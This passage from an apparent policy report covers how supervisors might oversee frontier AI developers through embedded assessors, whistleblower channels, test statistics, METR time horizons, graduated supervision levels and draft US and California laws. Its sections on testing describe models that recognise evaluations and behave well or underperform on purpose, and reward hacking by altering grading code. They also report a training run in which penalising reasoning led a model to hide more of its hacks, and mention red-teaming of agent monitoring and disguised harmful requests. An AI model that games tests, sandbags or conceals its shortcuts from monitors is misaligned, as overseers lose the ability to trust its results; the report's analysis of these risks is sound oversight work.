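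OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the plans for the other two. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

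| Question | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access? | Six METR staff | Apollo Research (six people), METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What can they see? | Internal tools, roughly on a par with Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training records, test results or monitoring data, depending on the assessor |
| Whom can they talk to? | Anthropic encourages staff to treat them like colleagues | Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved |
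| Who can redact their reports? | Anthropic, in set categories such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | OpenAI, for confidential information |
| Who can delay or block publication? | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can ask for delays, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Who can end the access? | Anthropic, since no law makes it continue | OpenAI, for the same reason; Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks |

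OpenAI's terms give assessors much less access than an employee has. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

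The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because a review at release would miss these models and the ban keeps the results from the public. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee may act on them, but there is no guarantee that any government official will see them.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule helps keep Apollo from publishing rumor as fact, but it gives OpenAI some control over the most candid evidence.

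Delays are easier to defend. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense if the report would show attackers how to get in, but much less sense if it would only embarrass the company before a launch. A supervisor with the full findings could act on them before the public version came out.

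Anthropic's terms give assessors more freedom, though it is too early to know how much METR will be able to publish under them. METR began its study of research speed two months before Anthropic announced those terms, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. If the terms' narrower categories for redaction had applied, some of the missing evidence might have been published.

In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto a report, which partly answers Gyges by removing one way to silence critics. But METR still cannot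 order Anthropic to do anything, and its team of six is smaller than any of the New York Fed's teams for the largest banks.

Money seems a smaller problem in some of these arrangements than for the private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study apart from free use of the company's models, and OpenAI is providing Transluce only with computing costs, equipment and workspace. Goodfire's position is less clear. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

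Assessors can help improve a company's practices even without legal powers. In October 2026, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). It has also preliminarily agreed to another METR assessment of its monitoring. OpenAI chose to cooperate, but a supervisor would need to get the same result from a company that did not.

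### What can employees report?

Employees may know about a problem long before anyone records it in a log or a report. An engineer might know that a manager cut a test short, or that colleagues routinely ignore an alert. Supervisors therefore need a channel that staff can use to contact them without the company's permission, and a rule against punishing anyone who uses it.

A dispute at OpenAI shows what can happen without agreed rules. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking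 out.

The three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak recalled the company saying that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the messages and the policies. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in stopping staff from carelessly passing on secrets, even to a trusted evaluator. But a company could also use a broad confidentiality rule as a pretext to get rid of an awkward employee. If the law specified in advance what staff could tell a supervisor, and how, it would be much easier to distinguish legitimate enforcement from a pretext.

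Embedded assessors cannot fill this role under OpenAI's current terms. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This requirement helps protect confidential information, but it would also give an employee with a complaint about a senior manager good reason to stay silent.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Private assessors such as METR are not among the listed recipients. An engineer outside the safety team might not be protected, even if she was the first to notice that an agent had access to the wrong network.

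A better law would protect anyone who works on a frontier model, including contractors, and would override confidentiality agreements that stop them from reporting to the supervisor. The supervisor would keep the employee's name and the company's secrets confidential. The law would not protect staff who sent the same information to a newspaper or a competitor. Some reports would be mistaken or malicious, and officials would have to spend time checking them. The law should still protect honest mistakes, because an engineer who sees strange traffic cannot know what a later audit will find.

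## How much can tests prove?

Much of what a supervisor reads will be test results, and she may have to use them to defend a decision. In the imagined launch, she would need three kinds of test to learn whether the agent can break into a water utility's controller, whether it might do so unprompted, and whether its safeguards would stop a customer who asked for help breaking in.

A capability test shows what a model can do. Testers switch off the safeguards, give the agent good tools and plenty of time, and let it attack a simulated waterworks. If it gets in, they know it is capable of such an attack. If it fails, they learn less, because other testers with better tools might have succeeded.

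Behavioural tests show what a model tends to do. Testers create a situation in which misbehaviour would benefit the model, then watch how it acts. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) report that Google's model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though it tried to game its grading in rare cases during training.

To test safeguards, people play the attacker. They disguise a harmful request as a student's homework, for example, or split it into harmless-looking pieces.

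A good result on one question cannot make up for a bad one on another. A well-behaved agent can still help a criminal who gets past its safeguards, and filters on customers' requests don't stop an agent from misbehaving inside the company. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on the same model, assesses dangerous capabilities, safeguards and alignment separately. Supervisors should insist on that separation and refuse a single overall safety score.

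### How long a task can a model complete?

METR's time horizon is one of the most widely cited measures of capability. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. For most tasks, it averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the task's length. A simple version of the curve is:

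chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 20 November 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

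A 27-hour horizon is based on how long tasks take people. Models usually finish a task several times faster, so the figure does not mean that a model can work alone for 27 hours. It also does not mean that a model can replace an experienced employee for three days, because METR's human testers come to each task without background knowledge, like new hires. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

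The horizon is also the task length at which a model fails half the time. If b is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of 6.75 hours, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. The value of b differs between models, so these figures are only illustrative. A hospital or a water company would care most about 99 per cent reliability, but METR does not publish a horizon for that level because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

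The update also included work that computers cannot easily score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is easiest to use where a computer can check the answer, so progress in coding may not fully carry over to work that depends on judgement. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks.

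### Why capability is getting harder to measure

METR needed new tasks because the old ones were nearly too easy to measure the best models. It had warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable on the earlier set. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A supervisor might want very different precautions at the two ends of that range.

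Long tasks also take many hours of human work to calibrate. In January METR (2026) disclosed that it had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Having three people each attempt 100 tasks of 27 hours would take 8,100 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. At the current pace, the best models' horizon would double several times in that period.

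Small choices can change the result too. About 15 per cent of METR's earlier tasks were public, so a developer could have trained on them, even by accident. In March METR (2026) found that leaving them out made little difference for most models but cut the estimated time horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40 per cent, although the model's high scores on those tasks seemed legitimate. By one method, correcting errors in the human task times would lower the leading models' horizons by about 30 per cent, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent.

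The rate of growth looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which might also affect the doubling time.

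Even if an AI's time horizon were measured perfectly, equal proportional increases in it would not represent equal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the AIs than tasks that take people two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A law that tightened oversight at every tenfold increase would treat these two gains as equal.

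In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) makes a more basic criticism, that benchmark tasks are too tidy. Naam compares extrapolations of METR's results with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a good reason not to infer from a benchmark what an agent can do in a real workplace. It does not show that METR's measurements are wrong by those amounts, because Naam tested extrapolations from another index and the companies' work is a different mix of tasks. A supervisor could use time horizons to notice that capability is rising, then look at the agent's record in its actual job.

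#### From under 1 per cent to 100 per cent in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 tests models' reasoning in unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 per cent (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent, a result verified by ARC Prize (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

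A test stops distinguishing between models near the top and bottom of its scale. In March, a slightly better model would barely have outscored a weak one on ARC-AGI-3. Now a successor to Astra could be twice as capable without scoring any higher, which evaluators call saturation. If a law had set a threshold at 50 per cent on this test, officials might have spent most of the summer writing guidance for a threshold that the leading models had passed by autumn. A supervisor should therefore have harder tests ready before she needs them.

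Astra got its perfect score on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3 per cent, behind the 79 per cent that Mowshowitz reports for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The software around a model can add about 30 points to its score. For dangerous abilities, supervisors should look at the highest score anyone has obtained with any setup, since an attacker would use the best setup available.

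### How many clean tests are enough?

Capability tests check whether a model can do something at least some of the time, but safety often depends on things it must almost never do, such as opening the wrong valve.

Suppose the water-utility agent completes n simulated jobs without a single dangerous mistake. If its chance of such a mistake is p on every job, and the jobs are independent of one another, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate consistent with that record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

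(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 jobs without a failure, the agent might still fail as often as three times in every 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that it fails no more than once in 10,000 jobs, the developer would need about 30,000 jobs without a failure. If one job failed, the developer would need about 47,000 jobs in total, with no other failure.

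An agent that takes a million actions a day and fails once in every 10,000 would fail 100 times a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. Whether 100 failures matter depends on the agent's reach and responsibility. A water company could tolerate 100 badly worded emails a day but not 100 wrong commands to its pumps. If a person approved each command, they would catch some of those mistakes, so the same test result might justify one use and not another.

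The calculation also assumes that every trial adds new information. METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. Testers learn very little from repeating such a task. A developer might reach 30,000 trials by running 5,000 scenarios six times each. If the scenario alone decided the outcome, the developer would in effect have only 5,000 trials, and the bound would rise to six failures in 10,000, or 600 a day. A supervisor should ask how many different scenarios the developer used as well as how many times it ran them.

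#### Real use differs from the test

The scenarios must also resemble the agent's real work. After release, a customer may connect a kind of pump the testers never simulated, or the developer may update the model. The 30,000 clean trials would then have tested a setup that is no longer in use.

Attackers create a different problem, because they search for the few inputs on which a safeguard fails. A safeguard that works on 30,000 randomly chosen requests could still have a weakness that a skilled person can find and publish within a day. Developers should therefore report the share of requests blocked, and also how long experts took to get past the safeguard, how skilled they were, and what help they had.

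The agent may also recognise that it is being tested. A simulated waterworks, for example, might have no staff, no history and a password in an easily found file. If the agent behaves well whenever it recognises a simulation, its clean results there are not evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. If it recognised nine tests in ten, only 3,000 of the 30,000 trials would count, and the bound would rise from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. In practice, testers would not know which 3,000 trials those were, so they could not be sure of even the higher bound.

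A model that recognises a capability test might also do badly on purpose, which would make it look less dangerous than it is. Google's report covers both behaviours in its section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Testers can make simulations more convincing by building them from records of real jobs, and supervisors can compare test results with what the agent does after release. Neither method helps much with disasters too dangerous to stage and too rare to have appeared in the records.

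### Can written reasoning fill the gap?

Evaluators also search a model's written reasoning for signs that the model has recognised a test or plans to cheat. In 2025, METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that the review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

In October 2026 Google described how training can make such reviews misleading, using an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Models in training sometimes earn a good mark without doing the task, for example by altering the program that checks their code. Developers call these shortcuts reward hacking. In this run, the training process accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

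*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's report. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its answers rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change.

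Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and left 11 of them out of its reasoning. If signs of hacking are a fair measure of the total, it would have taken about 126 by the end and left out 46. A supervisor who only read the reasoning would have seen the number fall from 89 to about 80 and wrongly concluded that the model was cheating less.

She should therefore treat an admission in the reasoning as good evidence of a problem, and the absence of one as weak evidence of safety. By that standard, METR had stronger evidence that GPT-5 cheated than it had for its conclusion about underperformance. METR also based that conclusion on OpenAI's answers to a list of questions meant to establish whether the results could be misleading.

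A supervisor should ask whether training rewarded or penalized anything the model wrote in its reasoning. Staff might honestly answer no and be wrong, as Google's accident shows, so she should also check the training records. She can also give the model tasks in which ordinary software detects every shortcut, then measure what share of its shortcuts the model fails to mention. If that share rises from one version to the next, she should rely less on the reasoning.

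The 36.4 per cent figure comes from one small run, so it can't be taken as typical. But a developer that penalises a model's bad thoughts risks losing evidence of misbehaviour. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### Putting the evidence together

Since no single test can show that a model is safe, a developer has to explain in its safety case how the results fit together. For the water-utility agent, the developer might claim that it can sell the agent to businesses for six months without making a successful attack on a waterworks much more likely. It could support the claim with three findings:

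- In capability tests, the agent broke into one type of controller and failed against all the others in common use.
- In safeguard tests, one disguised request for help in 100 got through.
- The company closes an account after five such requests.

With five tries, an attacker's chance of getting at least one request through is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5 per cent. The developer concludes that the company would probably shut the attacker out before any request got through.

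Setting the argument out like this shows that the conclusion depends on the five-request limit. An attacker who opened 40 accounts would have 200 tries, and the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. The developer's conclusion would then be wrong even if every figure in its case were correct. This calculation is for independent tries, and an attacker who learned from each refusal would have a higher chance of success.

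Critics object that safety cases invite one-sided argument, because the developer wants to sell the agent, chooses the evidence and writes the document. A neat argument can persuade officials more than it should. For example, in 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe.

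A supervisor can challenge the developer's safety case. She can demand the failed tests and the dissenting engineers' arguments, pay a team to open 40 accounts and see what happens, and make the developer state in advance what result would make it withdraw a claim. METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey was this kind of scrutiny. But the Nimrod's safety case had outside reviewers too, so a reviewer's signature is worth little unless the reviewer has really tried to prove the case wrong.

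This reply works only if the supervisor can see the evidence against the claim, and the public often can't. When METR studied research speed at Anthropic, it dealt with the company's redactions by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Public versions of safety cases should include a similar table, so that readers know which steps they have to take on trust.

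Time is the other constraint. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation, because software breaks and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. A supervisor with three weeks before the launch could not repeat every test in the developer's case. She would do best to start with the account limit, because the developer's conclusion depends on it and a small team could test it in days.

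## How should supervision tighten as capability and responsibility grow?

Suppose the developer fixes the account limit and the water-utility agent goes on sale. The supervisor now has to decide how closely to watch it alongside the other models she oversees. A graduated regime helps her divide her time by sorting AI systems into levels, setting stricter duties for higher levels, and specifying what moves a system up or down.

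### Levels in laboratories, aircraft and reactors

US laboratories use four biosafety levels. At level 1, students can handle harmless microbes on an open bench. At level 4, staff who study viruses such as Ebola wear suits with their own air supply or handle the viruses inside sealed cabinets. The level depends on the work as well as the microbe. A hospital laboratory can test blood that contains HIV at level 2, but a company that produces concentrated HIV in industrial volumes needs level 3.

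Aircraft makers grade software by what would happen if it failed. Their main standard, DO-178C, has five levels, from E, where a failure would not affect safety, to A, where it could cause a crash. A maker must meet 71 objectives for level A, 26 for level D and none for level E. The same code could therefore need no special checks in the entertainment system and the strictest checks in the flight controls.

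The oversight system that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission introduced for nuclear plants in 2000 is designed to adjust as a plant's performance changes. Inspectors rate each problem green, white, yellow or red, from least to most serious. A plant with only green results gets the basic programme of inspections, while worse or repeated problems bring more inspections and eventually a shutdown. To return to the basic programme, the operator has to find the cause of a problem, fix it and let inspectors check the repair. Officials can depart from the scheme in unusual cases, but only with the approval of the agency's most senior manager.

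AI supervisors would need this last feature most, because an agent's job can change long after its release. They would also need a way to grade responsibility. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a scale of autonomy with five levels:

- 0: the system answers questions and does nothing else
- 1: it can use a tool while answering, but only if a person confirms
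- 2: it carries out plans with many steps, and people check it along the way
- 3: it works for long periods with authority to act on the outside world
- 4: it can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it runs

They adapted the idea from a scale by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent.

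Such scales measure how much a person has delegated, but not what the system can damage. An agent that books meeting rooms all week and one that moves money all week could both be at level 3. Toh and Jain therefore grade capability, purpose and field of use separately, and give a system the highest of the three tiers. This avoids the flaw in Mehta's formula, in which a reach of zero cancels out any amount of capability.

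Level 4 also mixes what a system can do with what it is allowed to do. A model may be capable of starting other agents in a job where it isn't allowed to. A supervisor should grade the permissions, then use the activity logs to check that the system stays within them.

### One model, three jobs

Suppose a company uses the same frontier model to draft letters, pay invoices and help develop the model's successor. Supervision based only on capability would be equally strict for all three uses, because the weights and test scores are identical.

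Toh and Jain's rule would do the same. A frontier model is already in their top tier, and they do not let a harmless purpose lower the tier that capability requires. That makes sense for deciding who should have access to a model, since a thief who stole the weights from the drafting service would have the whole model. But the rule would not help a supervisor decide which of the three uses to examine first.

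She could solve this by setting one level for the model and another for each use. The developer's duties to protect the weights, test for dangerous abilities and report incidents would depend on the model's capability and apply to all three uses. Further duties would depend on the reach and responsibility of each use. The table shows how this might work, using illustrative levels from 1 to 4.

| | Drafting assistant | Payments agent | AI researcher |
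|---|---|---|---|
| Level if only capability counts | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reach | Text that a user pastes in | Supplier records and a company bank account | Training code, computing clusters and the successor's weights |
| Responsibility | None, since a person sends every letter | Pays invoices of up to €5,000 without approval | Chooses experiments, changes training code and starts other agents |
| Toh and Jain's autonomy level | 0 | 3 | 4 |
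| Serious failure | A misleading letter | Thousands of payments to a fraudster | A hidden flaw in the successor and in whatever the successor builds |
| Level of this use | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Extra duties | Incident reports | Spending limits, full logs, a tested off switch and monthly figures for unapproved payments | Outside tests before internal use, human approval of major changes and constant access for the supervisor |
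| How to move down | Already at the lowest level | Lower the limit or restore human approval | Remove access to training code or restore human approval |

If the payments agent handles 2,000 invoices a day, it could lose at most €10 million a day. If the company lowers the limit to €200 per invoice, that maximum falls to €400,000, and the supervisor might move the agent down to level 2 even though nobody has retrained or retested the model. But an employee could raise the limit again in an afternoon, so the company should have to notify the supervisor before an increase takes effect.

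The researcher needs the highest level even though it has no customers and cannot spend money. A payment limit contains the damage from a bad payment, but a flaw in a successor could spread to every product built on it. Developers have acknowledged this kind of risk. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), the safety policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon covered autonomous AI improvement.

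Someone also has to assign the levels, and Toh and Jain compare three candidates. Developers can do it quickly, but nobody verifies the result. Lawmakers have more authority but act slowly and make crude distinctions. Toh and Jain prefer the third, an independent evaluation body that publishes its criteria and audits developers' evidence. For the lowest levels, though, a developer could choose the level and start at once, because a mistake would do little harm and the supervisor could correct it later. For levels 3 and 4, the supervisor should confirm the choice first.

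Toh and Jain would also provisionally move a system up a tier if its developer had not yet shown that it met the safety requirements. This is a good default because the developer is best placed to produce the missing evidence and would have a reason to do so quickly.

### Triggers fixed in advance, or judgement?

Stock exchanges show the advantage of a fixed trigger. US exchanges normally stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent in a day, and close for the day if it falls 20 per cent. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the exchanges wrote this rule in calm conditions, so nobody has to make the decision in a panic. An AI supervisor would face similar pressure if she had to tighten oversight a week before a launch worth billions. She could resist it more easily if a certain test result moved the model to level 4 by law.

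But supervisors have no index of danger comparable to an exchange's index, which is known to two decimal places. A developer could train a model for the test that sets the trigger, or the test could become too easy, as ARC-AGI-3 did within eight months. A fixed trigger would also miss a danger nobody had thought of when choosing the test.

A supervisor who used her judgement could respond to the water-utility agent's success against one type of controller even if no rule mentioned controllers. But the developer would find her decisions harder to predict, and she might hesitate to make an unpopular one. The best arrangement is to let fixed triggers raise a system's level automatically and let the supervisor raise it sooner if she gives written reasons. An early increase could lapse after 90 days unless she renews it, so that she can respond quickly to a worrying sign without leaving a developer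 under strict controls because of a suspicion that nobody followed up.

Moving a model to lighter supervision should require evidence. If a test result triggered the tighter supervision, one lower score would not be enough to relax it, because the model might have done badly on purpose or the testers might have used weaker tools. If the trigger was new access from a customer, the supervisor could relax supervision as soon as she had confirmed that the access was gone. She should also have a deadline for answering requests to relax supervision. Otherwise she may leave unnecessary controls in place, because hardly anyone would notice them and she would be blamed if she relaxed one and something went wrong.

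Another option is to tie a limit on capability to a safety milestone, which is how Kaplan describes OpenAI's proposed common limits. This has an advantage over a pause with a fixed end date, which could end before anyone had solved the problem. But a company that wants to train its next model should not decide alone whether it has reached the milestone.

### How often should a supervisor check?

A fixed trigger is only useful if someone looks at the measurement often enough. METR's finding that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months gives a rough way to compare different intervals. Over a period of *m* months, they grow by a factor of:

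growth = 2^(m / 3.6)

| Time between checks | Growth in time horizon | Where this interval appears |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 times | Longest early access under the June 2026 executive order |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | California's summaries of internal risk |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | Verifiers' reports under the July version of the FRONTIER Act |
| 12 months | 10 times | Illinois's independent audits, from 2028 |
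| 18 months | 32 times | Wait for most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act |

These figures assume the trend holds. If the doubling time rose to seven months, time horizons would grow only about 3.3-fold between annual audits. If it fell to 1.8 months, they would grow about 100-fold.

Time horizon also doesn't measure danger. A model can become ten times better at long software tasks without becoming any better at helping someone make a biological weapon, and a small improvement in one skill can make a model dangerous. The calculation does show how quickly a supervisor's knowledge goes out of date, which is a good argument against relying on annual audits.

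She can use the same formula to choose how often to check and how early a trigger should apply. If she wanted time horizons to grow by no more than half between checks, she would have to check about every nine weeks. Suppose instead that she checked every three months and wanted stricter duties to apply before any model reached a 50-hour horizon. A model just below the trigger at one check could have a horizon 1.8 times as long by the next, so she would have to set the trigger at about 28 hours. With annual checks, she would have to set it at five hours, which the best public models have already passed.

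A regular schedule should set only the longest permitted gap between checks. A new model can bring a sudden jump in capability, and a customer can give an old model access to a bank account on any day. The supervisor should therefore also check when a developer finishes a much more capable model, before the developer uses it internally, and whenever an existing use gains major new access or stops requiring human approval.

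Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that developers publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. A supervisor who needs four weeks to check a model can keep up with a developer who builds one every ten weeks. If AI research agents cut the building time to three weeks, unchecked models will pile up, even if every check is excellent. The supervisor would then have to check faster, check less thoroughly or make the developer wait.

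### The draft SAFE AI Act

Three proposals in Congress would let the US government block a dangerous model. One of them, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, would also let the government limit how quickly models improve. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the act on 19 November 2026 and, according to Targeted News Service, had released the text as a discussion draft by 2 December. Sponsors use a discussion draft to invite comments before they introduce a bill, so the act imposes no duties yet.

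*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks this proposal as the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. The AI researcher in the earlier example would therefore be tested before it worked on the successor's training code. The other two proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations for testing. MONITOR would require a licence before any advanced model is released, while the revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

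Under the SAFE AI Act, models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also need safety frameworks and would have to report incidents. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that violations would bring civil penalties and that states could adopt stronger protections. Government evaluators would avoid the problem of verifiers depending on developers for income, but the government would have to recruit enough of them.

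#### Limits on growth and on inputs

The draft's most unusual provision would let CAISI, the federal testing centre, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs they use to develop frontier models.

Limiting how fast capability grows requires a way to measure it. Suppose CAISI let time horizons double once a year, and a developer whose model had a 27-hour horizon trained a successor that tested at 81 hours six months later. At the permitted rate, that increase would take 19 months, so the developer would have to keep the new model out of use for another 13 months. During that time, spies could try to steal the model, and staff would have to resist using it for their own research. The developer could also dispute the test result, since estimates of long time horizons are very uncertain.

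Officials could enforce a limit on the inputs used to make a model, such as computing power, before the model is finished. But they would have less control over the result, because a new training method might let a company make rapid progress within the limit.

CAISI could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that the two powers together would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Much would depend on what counts as "meaningful". Suppose an engineer has to approve 400 of the AI researcher's code changes in a day. At one minute each, that takes nearly seven hours, and she may understand very few of them. Evaluators could test her review by hiding 50 flawed changes among the real ones. If she rejected only ten, her approval would offer much less protection than someone reading the company's records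 would expect.

#### Liability and the long wait

The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would fit the break-in at Hugging Face, since no person directed the agents step by step. The victim would have a claim against the developer even if no supervisor had noticed the problem. The threat of such claims would give developers a reason to be careful between inspections, though it would do little to discourage them from risking a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

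Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem. At the current rate of growth, the time horizon of the best public models would rise in that time from 27 hours to about 860, or more than 21 weeks of full-time work for a person. The government would need some of those 18 months to hire evaluators and write standards. But it does not need finished standards to collect incident reports or to place its first evaluators inside the largest companies, so Congress could put those measures into effect much sooner.

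### California's plan to cap self-improvement

California might act before Congress does. On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations he had commissioned in a September executive order. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations would give the state the power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. The state would also set baseline standards for all AI developers, require them to verify that they can contain risks, and expand incident reporting.

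The plan calls for independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this as independent monitors in the labs. They would fill a large gap in SB 53, which gives officials no right to test models. Monitors present during training could also tell officials when a model began to do more of the research, which officials would otherwise learn from a quarterly summary.

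Legislators would have to decide what to cap. The governor's office describes recursive self-improvement as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor without human input. A company could escape a law that used those words by having an employee press a button once a day. A cap on the share of research that AI leads would be harder to evade, but companies and officials would argue over who had led each project. Hashim and colleagues mention a cap on the percentage of a company's computing power used for research and development, and officials could check that more easily.

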